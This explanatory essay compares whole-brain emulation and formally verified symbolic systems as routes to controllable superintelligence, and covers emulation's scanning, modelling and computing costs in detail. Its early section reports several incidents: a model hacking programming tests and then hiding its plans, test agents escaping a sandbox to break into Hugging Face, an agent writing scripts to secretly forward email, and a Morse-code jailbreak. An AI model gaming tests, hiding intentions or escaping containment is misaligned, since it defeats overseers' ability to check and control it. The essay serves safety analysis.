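# Emulated minds and verifiable symbolic systems as routes to controllable superintelligence

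## What are the two proposals, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one yet. Companies that hope to do so work almost entirely with trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from parameters that an algorithm fits to data rather than from rules that people wrote. Two other proposals use different methods. Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into a computer and then scale the copy up. A verifiable symbolic system would consist of explicit programs and logical statements, and its builders would prove mathematically that its behaviour stays within stated limits. Advocates of both want a superintelligence that people can control, and they doubt that trained networks will give them one.

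### Superintelligence and control

Definitions of superintelligence differ a little. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) requires an AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The weaker standard of "nearly all cognitive work" is enough to raise the worry about control, since a system could lack a few human skills and still out-plan everyone who might want to stop it. The definition also doesn't specify what the system consists of, so a greatly improved copy of a human mind or a program would qualify.

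A system is controllable if people can set what it does, correct it and stop it, and have good reason to expect this to remain true. The hard part is having good reason to expect it, because a system might obey for years without anyone knowing why, and then nobody would know whether it will still obey after the next upgrade. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, requires a guarantee to include the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for instance the mean time between failures. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control, the opposite condition, as people no longer being able to dependably steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits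 or shut it down.

Some sceptics think no superintelligence could meet the standard. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, no matter how those are built. That would rule out full control under either proposal, so anyone who pursues one must reject the conclusion or settle for less than full control.

### Why trained networks are hard to control

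A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, and a colleague can read them to find out why it did something. The developers of a trained network choose its architecture, its data and the signal that rewards good outputs. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs score well. Any rules the network ends up following are spread across those parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules and have had some success, but nobody can yet read a large network the way an engineer reads code. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes how researchers located concepts such as deception and power-seeking inside a language model and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. They claimed only that the approach might plausibly help with safety.

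Developers therefore rely on tests, which cover only some situations. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions whenever the request came in Morse code. People discovered this only after its release. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* argues that a failed search for dangerous behaviour provides little evidence about how a system will behave in the great variety of situations it will meet in use, and even less if the system can behave well for the length of a test. The review compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which emitted less during emissions tests than on the road.

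Developers also cannot inspect a network's goals directly, so they infer them from behaviour, which is only sometimes consistent enough for this. Trying to correct a bad goal can remove the evidence for it. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a model that found ways to pass programming tests without solving the intended problems, and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it kept making them but learned to hide them.

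An incident in July 2026 shows all this outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision) could exploit security flaws. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July. OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

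According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents were looking for the answers to the test, probably without malice. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, nevertheless listed a misaligned goal among the conditions that combined in the incident. Both accounts are inferences from the agents' behavior, because nobody could inspect their goal directly.

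The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the episode. Its default interpretation was that OpenAI and others had neglected basic cybersecurity, which better security measures would fix. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing.

A smaller event weakly supports the more serious reading, because the system's developer could only guess at the cause. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, Hindustan Times reported. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to make its models resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads), but said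 it was uncertain.

Trained networks may still be controllable. Interpretability may improve, and monitoring and restricted access can prevent many harms even when nobody understands how the system works internally. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends combining several such safeguards. The narrower case against relying on trained networks is that present confidence in them rests on good behaviour so far and failed searches for bad behaviour, both of which become weaker evidence as a system grows more capable than the people testing it. The UN panel's preliminary report, quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, warned that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

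### Copying a person

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. Here, "the emulation" means the running copy, and "the original" means the biological person whose brain it copies. To make an emulation, researchers would need, among much else, the connectome (a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them) and the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience, over milliseconds to weeks.

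The proposal depends on distinguishing emulation from simulation, though the two words are often used interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, so it behaves as the original does for the same reasons.

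Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, perhaps very convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same pages. The diary model is a learned imitation, meaning a model of a person fitted to their behaviour or recorded brain activity without a scan of the brain's wiring. The difference between an imitation and an emulation matters a great deal for control, because the difficult questions about a superintelligence concern situations that no diary covers, such as how this person would act with powers that no human has ever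 had.

Nobody knows whether an emulation of a brain could stop at neurons and synapses or would have to model individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues place models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included and the extent to which connections can change. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. They also set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation, but stress that reaching it does not make the model accurate. They treat accuracy separately as fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches its original in brain activity, behaviour and later development.

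The argument for control is roughly that a faithful copy of a decent person's brain would keep whatever makes that person honest or reluctant to hurt others. Nobody would need to write human values in a formal language or hope that a reward signal conveys them, because the copy would already have them. People also have some practice at judging one another, and the builders could choose to copy someone with decades of past conduct to judge, which a newly trained network doesn't have.

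Advocates of whole brain emulation have different hopes for it. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes two of them, that emulation could be an alternative route to very powerful AI, with better values built in, and that it could multiply trusted human thinkers during a dangerous period. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI* describes a more modest hope, that attempting emulation would teach researchers enough about human nature to help them align other systems. The LessWrong memo concludes that the safety case for emulation is weak and that there is no obvious reason to trust emulations more than AI.

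The idea of emulation as a technical project owes most to the 2008 roadmap. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then listed it with artificial intelligence among the possible paths to superintelligence, which brought it into the debate about control. In a paper submitted in 2017, Daniel Eth compares three routes to human-level AI: design from scratch, emulation of a particular brain, and "neuromorphic" AI, which follows the brain's principles only loosely. He reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and it would not be a copy of anyone. An emulation project that stopped halfway might produce this kind of AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon described a world with emulations only as a place from which people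 might build safe AI, not as a stable end point.

### Building from rules and proofs

A symbolic system, such as a tax calculator, works by explicit rules, programs or logical statements that people can read and analyse. Readability alone does not make a large program safe, so the proposal adds formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design meets its specification. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

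Testing a list-sorting program on a million lists shows only that it sorts those lists correctly, while a proof of correctness covers every possible list. This kind of verification already works for some serious software. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's memory and processes). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which provides a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

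Unlike a kernel's specification, the specification of an AI system that acts in the world has to mention the world. A proof about the system's effects is therefore carried out within a world model, a mathematical description of the environment. Russell and colleagues give the general form of the theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. They distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from the question of whether the requirement was a good one ("Did I build the right system?"). In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy the requirement by repeatedly dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again.

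The approach is attractive for superintelligence in particular because of the proof checker, a small program that tests whether each step of a proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Finding a proof can take extraordinary ability, but a simple machine can check one step by step. People could therefore use programs or actions proposed by a system far cleverer than themselves without having to trust that system. They would demand a proof that each proposal meets the specification and refuse any that fails the check.

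In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control because, however intelligent a system becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably ...". In their plan, trained networks help discover knowledge, write programs and search for proofs, but the powerful systems that people finally deploy would generally not be networks, because networks' inner workings look too messy to verify. *The Singapore Consensus*, which Tegmark helped plan, is more cautious. It states that formal verification gives a 100 percent guarantee *given specified assumptions*, but that with current methods it cannot provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

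The underlying ideas are fairly old. In his 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its compliance. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which began as a document for a 2015 conference, brought the idea of verifiable AI to a wide audience. More than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter.

### Resemblance and proof

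The two proposals give people different reasons to trust a machine. An emulation is meant to be trusted because it works as a known person does, and that person was trustworthy. Trust in a symbolic system is based on proof, regardless of the system's character, if it has one.

An emulated mind would be opaque in much the same way as a trained network. Nobody wrote the rules in a human brain, others have to infer its goals from behaviour, and a perfect copy would be about as hard to understand as the original. Emulation doesn't remove this opacity, but it does offer a familiar kind of mind. That may be worth having, because a good person's judgement extends to situations that nobody foresaw, while a list of requirements does not. But the benefit depends on the copy being faithful, on having judged the original person correctly, and on the person's character surviving a change of circumstances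 more drastic than any human has been through.

A proof that a system meets its specification removes the need to judge the system's character. Safety then depends entirely on the specification and the world model. A valid proof holds however clever the system is, but it covers only what the specification mentions, and only if the world fits the model.

*Keep the Future Human* calls for both a reason to trust a system and a numerical estimate of how likely it is to be safe. An emulation offers a reason but hardly an estimate, since nobody can calculate the odds that a given person would stay honest when running at a thousand times human speed. A proof appears to provide both, but its conclusion is certain only if its assumptions hold, and someone still has to estimate how likely that is.

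Neither proposal has ever had wide support in the field. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted online in 2025, reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and 29 percent included whole-brain emulation. The figure was 46 percent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and zero among the most-cited AI researchers. A decade later, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* put formally guaranteed AI and emulation in one category, "safety by design", and found two company papers in it, compared with 19 on mechanistic interpretability.

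## What would it take to copy a human brain into a computer?

To copy a brain, researchers would record its activity while the person was alive, preserve and scan the tissue, and trace the wiring in the images. They would then work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the resulting model on a computer, and give it a body and surroundings. Early mistakes are hard to repair because the scan destroys the brain, so researchers cannot go back for a measurement they missed. How much they have to measure depends on what they would accept as a copy.

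### What counts as an emulation

The minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, which they call a "minimal brain emulation", is demanding:

- a complete and accurate connectome, with verified synapses
- neurons from roughly the whole body, not only the brain
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells other than neurons
- full plasticity, meaning that connections change in strength, grow and disappear
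- neurons divided into compartments, so that different parts of a cell can do different things at once
- several interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond), with feedback
- time steps of microseconds or less

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives a looser definition. It requires approximately all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types and time steps short enough to follow spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. It allows "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit with no internal spatial structure, and leaves out plasticity and neuromodulators. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, keeps most of the longer list, adds a virtual body, and calls the result a "biologically faithful"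 emulation.

So a model whose synapses never change could count as a minimal emulation under one definition but not the other. Controlling a superintelligence by copying a trustworthy person requires the stricter definition, because the copy must keep resembling that person for years. In a later essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), Schons lists changes in the wiring as one of the components any viable emulation needs, and adds that no existing model has every component.

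### Recording a living brain

Modellers can use recordings of neural activity to set values that a wiring map doesn't show, such as how readily a neuron fires, and later to test the finished model. Schons's ideal is an hour-long recording that distinguishes single cells at more than 40 frames a second.

No existing method can record every neuron in a brain and also distinguish individual spikes. Electrodes record individual spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons near the probe. Calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is too slow to separate individual spikes in many of them. Functional MRI covers a whole living human brain without surgery but cannot resolve single neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's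 neurons at once with single-neuron resolution.

Recording neurons throughout a large brain is physically difficult because brain tissue scatters light, and microscopes can make out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee only speculative technologies for recording all the neurons of even a mouse at useful speeds. Doctors record from very small regions of human brains during treatment, and Schons estimates that these recordings cover about 0% of human neurons. Chemical signals are even harder to record. A mouse brain contains between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of them classical signalling molecules, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

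Observing neural activity is also a weak way to learn which neurons affect which. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because a third drives both. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light, so an experimenter can switch one on and see what follows. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to run such experiments systematically in small animals, using the wiring map as a guide. Nobody could do the same across a human brain. Researchers could record at best a small sample of a person's brain activity for testing the copy, and they would have to infer most of the missing values from the preserved tissue, using rules learned elsewhere.

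### Preserving and scanning the tissue

Technicians preserve an animal's brain by pumping fixative chemicals through it as the animal dies, then remove the brain and cut it up for imaging. The thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) are around 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Tracing them requires images with voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels, of about 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope can't provide this resolution because it blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

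Electron microscopes show far finer detail, but only in ultra-thin sections or on a freshly exposed surface, so the tissue has to be sliced or milled away. Expansion microscopy gets around the resolution limit of light microscopes by enlarging the specimen. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel, break down its protein structure and let the gel swell in water. Expanded sixteenfold in each direction, a 1.2-litre human brain would fill almost five cubic metres. Nobody could survive either procedure. X-ray imaging doesn't require cutting or swelling the specimen, but it still uses preserved tissue, which high doses of radiation damage. MRI works on living people, but its resolution is far too low. A cube 100 micrometres wide, which is high resolution for functional MRI, would contain a trillion 10-nanometre voxels.

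The original therefore has to die, or be dying already, for the copy to exist. The team also gets only one attempt, so if a molecule turns out to matter and nobody stained for it, that information is lost.

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The expansion microscopy figures are based largely on LICONN, a 2025 method that its developers demonstrated on about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

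| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Under 10 nm across a section; depth depends on section thickness, often 30–100 nm | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
| Molecular information | Very little | About 20 proteins, through repeated rounds of staining |
| Speed per instrument | 100–200 million voxels a second in continuous use, with 91 beams | 17 million voxels a second (LICONN); 946 million with faster optics, at a resolution too coarse for tracing |
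| Price per instrument | $0.5–10 million | $175,000–250,000 for the faster optics |

The molecular row may matter most. Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but reveals little about which receptors it contains, and receptors help determine what the synapse does. LICONN can label excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the same images used for tracing. It can also reveal gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopists tend to miss. However, large pieces of tissue can swell unevenly during expansion and distort the wiring.

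### The price of a human scan

The 2026 forum memo that called the safety case for emulation weak also estimates what emulation would cost. Its author wrote it with help from an AI model, which drafted most of the appendices that contain the detailed calculations. The numbers therefore need checking against the 2025 report that many of them come from.

The memo is wrong that twenty electron microscopes scanned a mouse brain in about four years. Zanichelli and colleagues only estimated that it would take twenty 91-beam microscopes that long, running day and night. No mouse connectome exists, and the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is about one cubic millimetre, out of roughly 500.

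The number is usable as a projection. Twenty microscopes running for four years make 80 microscope-years, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so it would take 192,000 microscope-years. Elsewhere in the same report, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a mouse brain would occupy 40 to 50 such microscopes for five years, which would raise the human figure to around half a million.

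Scanning a human brain by electron microscopy would cost around $100 billion, according to the memo. That is optimistic at the report's prices. If maintenance costs as much as the microscopes themselves, the 192,000 microscope-years needed would cost about $38 billion with $500,000 microscopes that last five years, or $1.3 trillion with $10 million microscopes that last three. The report also gives running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and at the lower rate the scan would cost $1.7 trillion.

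Expansion microscopy looks cheaper, but this depends on one large assumption. LICONN needed 6.5 hours for its thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and a human brain would take some 900,000 microscope-years. The memo's figure of 16,000 microscope-years assumes that someone combines LICONN's tissue preparation with the faster optics, which read voxels 56 times as quickly. Buying 16,000 such instruments would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion. The $4 billion is better read as a target than as a price quote, because nobody has yet built the combination and extra rounds of staining would require more imaging.

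### From images to a connectome

Turning brain scans into a wiring map has so far cost more than taking them. Software aligns the images, decides which voxels belong to the same cell and marks the synapses. With one image every 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images, and a single damaged section can cause the software to split the axon in two or merge it with a neighbour. People then have to find and correct the errors.

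Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would take 3.4 trillion hours. Many neurons are simpler than pyramidal cells, so the true figure would be lower, but still far too high for people to do the work. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, reportedly speeds up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images, which would still leave about 40 billion hours. A human connectome requires software that traces neurons with almost no human checking, and accurately enough that the remaining errors don't change the person.

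In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons says he now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, PATHFINDER and protein barcodes. Researchers have imaged whole mouse brains with expansion microscopy, but too coarsely to trace the wiring. They have demonstrated the barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of tissue.

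Barcodes make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match two severed pieces of a cell by their shared colours, even across a gap. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour methods. The person being copied would need gene treatment throughout the brain before the scan, because viruses deliver the marker genes and only living neurons can make the proteins. One of the better intravenous viruses reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

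A summary sheet, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, has a chart of cost per neuron that marks $1 billion as the budget threshold for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. A budget of $100 billion allows little more than a dollar per human neuron. Schons puts current costs at about $100 per neuron in very small animals and over $1,000 in mice.

Storage is a smaller problem. Imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 2.4 zettabytes of raw images, roughly 15 percent of the world's digital storage in 2025. Compression has already shrunk such images 128-fold without harming later reconstruction. That would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold.

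### Why wiring alone does not fix behaviour

A connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, does not specify how strongly one neuron affects another, how much input a neuron needs before it fires, or how the chemicals around it change its response. Two brains with the same connectome could therefore behave differently, like two circuits with the same layout but different component values.

Some of these values leave visible traces. In 2021, Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy and showed that the size of a synapse in a mouse's sensory cortex reliably predicts its strength. This is encouraging for researchers who have only dead tissue to work with. However, the result covers one property in one brain region, and many other properties, such as how quickly a receptor responds or which ion channels line a membrane, depend on molecules rather than shape.

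Fitting the model to recordings doesn't fully solve the problem either, because different settings can produce the same activity. A model that matches the recordings may still have the wrong mechanism, and it may behave differently from the brain only in new situations.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to predict neurons' function from their structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the method to larger brains. This requires neurons to fall into types, so that measurements of a few members of each type can stand for the rest. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that every neuron has its own configuration of ion channels, and that if the variety were endless, measuring one neuron would reveal nothing about the next. It is unknown whether a method learned from fish and flies would work for human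 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the mouse as the critical test.

Carboncopies, an organisation that maintains a roadmap to whole-brain emulation, describes the same imbalance. It calls recent advances in structural scanning extraordinary but says detailed functional data from living brains remain difficult to collect.

### The update rules

Even a scan with every value filled in would describe a brain at only one moment. A person's brain changes as they read the news, and an emulation has to change in the same way. The rules for these changes operate on very different timescales, and researchers know less about the slower ones.

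A synapse that fires repeatedly becomes temporarily weaker or stronger over milliseconds to seconds. The Tsodyks–Markram model, a standard description of this effect, gives each synapse a pool of resources that shrinks with each spike and then refills. The model is simple but fits experiments well.

Over minutes to hours, synapses undergo longer-lasting changes, which most neuroscientists think underlie learning and memory. In the best-known rule for these changes, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the receiving neuron fires first. This simple rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies. Modellers have improved it by accounting for several spikes, or by simulating the calcium that flows into the cell and triggers the change.

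Neurons grow new connections and drop old ones over days and weeks, so the connectome itself goes out of date. These changes involve making new proteins and switching genes on and off, which the usual timing rules don't represent.

Slow rules, such as those for how a synapse changes over a week, are hard to discover because sufficiently sharp imaging destroys the tissue, which is also why the scan is fatal. An experimenter would want sharp images of the synapse before and after the change, in a working brain, but these methods allow only one. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but they may not change as they would in a brain.

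Many modellers leave out the slow rules, which freezes the emulation's synapses. A frozen emulation could in principle draw on everything the original knew and respond sensibly for a short while, but it could not learn or form lasting memories. According to the forum memo, it would remain plausible for seconds or minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that both models behind their computing estimates have this limitation. Such a copy would be of little use as a researcher or overseer, since it could not follow a project from one day to the next and nobody could correct it by explaining its mistakes.

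Slightly wrong rules might be worse than missing ones, because the error would be harder to notice. The memo compares such errors to the effects of drugs and small genetic differences. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a one-letter difference in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. Yet people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo takes these findings as evidence that moment-to-moment signalling is robust while the update rules are delicate. If so, an emulation with faulty rules would stay coherent while its learning, emotions and personality drifted, like those of somebody on long-term medication.

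The comparison is suggestive but loose. Drugs of this kind also act directly on signalling, so their effects can't be attributed to the update rules alone. And people with different versions of COMT all count as normal, so a normal human character is compatible with some variation in the molecular machinery. But the comparison does show that small molecular differences can affect a mind without making it visibly defective. If a copy is valuable only for the original's judgement, a subtle drift over months is a serious fault, and a test on the first day would miss it.

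Measuring the rules would take an enormous number of fairly routine experiments. A laboratory would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a defined way, preserve them after a chosen interval and read out their molecular state. Each trial would give one before-and-after pair. The memo estimates that a million pairs would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million pairs $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. These estimates come from the appendices that the AI model mostly wrote, and the 2025 report contains nothing to check them against. If people share the rules and differ mainly in their wiring, much of this money might have to be spent only once. The COMT example suggests that people don't share the rules completely, so a careful team would also have to account for the genes of the person being copied.

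### How much detail is enough?

All these requirements depend on how much detail an emulation needs, which researchers still dispute. Some expect neurons and synapses to suffice, while others think an emulation may also need glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), hormones, the diffusion of signalling molecules, or even the shapes of individual proteins. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for a human brain, depending on the level of detail, so the highest figure is a thousand trillion times the lowest.

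An emulation might not need every detail of the brain. A brain never responds in exactly the same way twice, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any error smaller than this natural variation, so details with smaller effects could be left out. Quite simple equations also reproduce the firing of real neurons in many experiments. But the update rules depend on chemistry that those equations leave out, and an error smaller than the natural variation in any one second might add up over a year if it always pushed in the same direction.

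The most detailed emulation would follow every atom in the brain. Atom-level simulations often cover only billionths of a second or less, or a few millionths on powerful computers, while the channels in a neuron's membrane frequently take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Purpose-built supercomputers have brought progress, but Zanichelli and colleagues still consider simulating even a single neuron this way for any useful length of time out of reach. If minds depended on detail that fine, whole-brain emulation would be impossible with anything like present computers.

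Much lower figures also circulate, but they are for matching the brain's performance at tasks, not for copying a brain. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith gives a central estimate of about 10^15 operations a second as enough to match that performance. A machine could do so with entirely different internal workings, as an aeroplane flies without flapping. The estimate is therefore relevant to building something as clever as a person, but it does not show that the same computing power would be enough to reproduce a particular person's character.

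Zanichelli and colleagues want to measure everything in small animals and find out by experiment which details a model can lose and still behave like the animal. This is sensible and probably the only way to start, but the details a fish needs to hunt may not be the ones a person's honesty depends on. Until we know which details matter, a scan has to capture every one that might before the tissue is gone.

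### Running the model

Any computing estimate has to assume an answer to that dispute. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two models. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, with equations for the ion channels in each, and its synapses change only in the short term. The forum memo uses the report's published data to work through this model for a human brain.

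The computer advances the model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for every second of brain time. Each synapse needs about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 per second, so 170 trillion synapses need nearly 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. The 86 billion neurons add about 2 percent. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues give a rounded figure of 10^19 operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain, so the memo's estimate is consistent with its source.

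An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 67 × 10^12 operations a second of the kind that brain models need, so an emulation running at human speed would need roughly 200,000 of them. xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, could supply about half of what the emulation needs, or 6.7 × 10^18 operations a second, although lower-precision arithmetic could roughly double that. The 2025 report makes the task look easier by using the cluster's theoretical peak, which is above 10^20. That peak relies on circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, as trained networks require. Brain models are sparse and irregular, so they can't make much use of those circuits.

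Both arithmetic and memory are limits, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse and fetch it whenever they update it. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes.

| What sets the limit | Calculation | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 ÷ 67 × 10^12 operations a second | About 209,000 |
| Fetching data, with every synapse updated at every step | 27 × 10^18 ÷ 3 × 10^12 bytes a second | About 9 million |
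| Arithmetic, with synapses updated only when a spike arrives | 3.2 × 10^17 ÷ 67 × 10^12 operations a second | About 4,800 |
| Storing the synapses, by either method | 3 × 10^15 ÷ 80 × 10^9 bytes | 37,500 |

Updating everything at every step is impractical because moving the data would require millions of chips. Almost all of those updates would change nothing, since neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which removes most of the arithmetic and data movement. An idle synapse still takes as much memory as an active one, so memory becomes the limit, at 37,500 chips.

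The memo's central estimate is nevertheless 20,000 chips, and its optimistic estimate is 10,000. Twenty thousand H100s hold 1.6 petabytes, so the model has to shrink. If it also has to learn, it starts out larger, at around 5 petabytes, because long-term plasticity requires extra information about each synapse. The memo closes the gap by storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses, but notes that nobody has validated such deletion in detailed brain models. Weak synapses may also hold part of what the original person knew or cared about, so compression could make the copy less faithful even if the scan was accurate.

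Better chips are a safer source of savings. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 10,400 of them would store 3 petabytes without discarding anything. Communication between the chips could still slow the simulation down. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a much simplified model of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. Simulating one second took two minutes, which Schons blames on the connections between the chips. Even so, the computing problem looks solvable with money and engineering. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

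### A body and surroundings

People deprived of sensation and movement soon develop functional deficits, and a faithful emulation of a human brain presumably would too. It therefore needs simulated senses, a way to act, and an environment that responds. Physics engines developed for robotics already provide much of the software for this.

Researchers disagree over how closely the body has to match the original's. Some skills depend on the length and weight of a person's limbs, and part of the adjustment to those limbs lies in the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also constantly influence mood, drives and temperament. On the view that the match must be close, a brain in a generic body would be a somewhat different person.

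Others reply that people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through cochlear implants without becoming someone else. They argue that long-term memories and personality reside in the brain, while the rest of the body mostly affects passing states. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe this position, an adequate body would then be enough, provided that the emulated brain can adapt to it. Adapting to a new body is a form of learning, so an emulation can use a simpler body only if its update rules already work.

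## How far has brain emulation got?

No model of an animal's brain yet meets the stricter definition of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues scored the existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none did well on all ten. Emulation of the fruit fly is furthest along, because researchers have a complete map of its brain's wiring and can easily switch chosen neurons on and off in living flies. Coverage is much lower in larger brains, as these figures from 2025 show.

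| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Single-neuron recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten individual worms | About 150 neurons in the head |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain, still awaiting full proofreading | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | The upper third of the brain, 8–12 times a second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million neurons in the cortex |
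| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny regions, during medical treatment |

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the first connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. The work took 15 years, and they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images. They combined sections from five animals, so the map did not describe any one worm. Later maps of individual worms showed that up to 40 or 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

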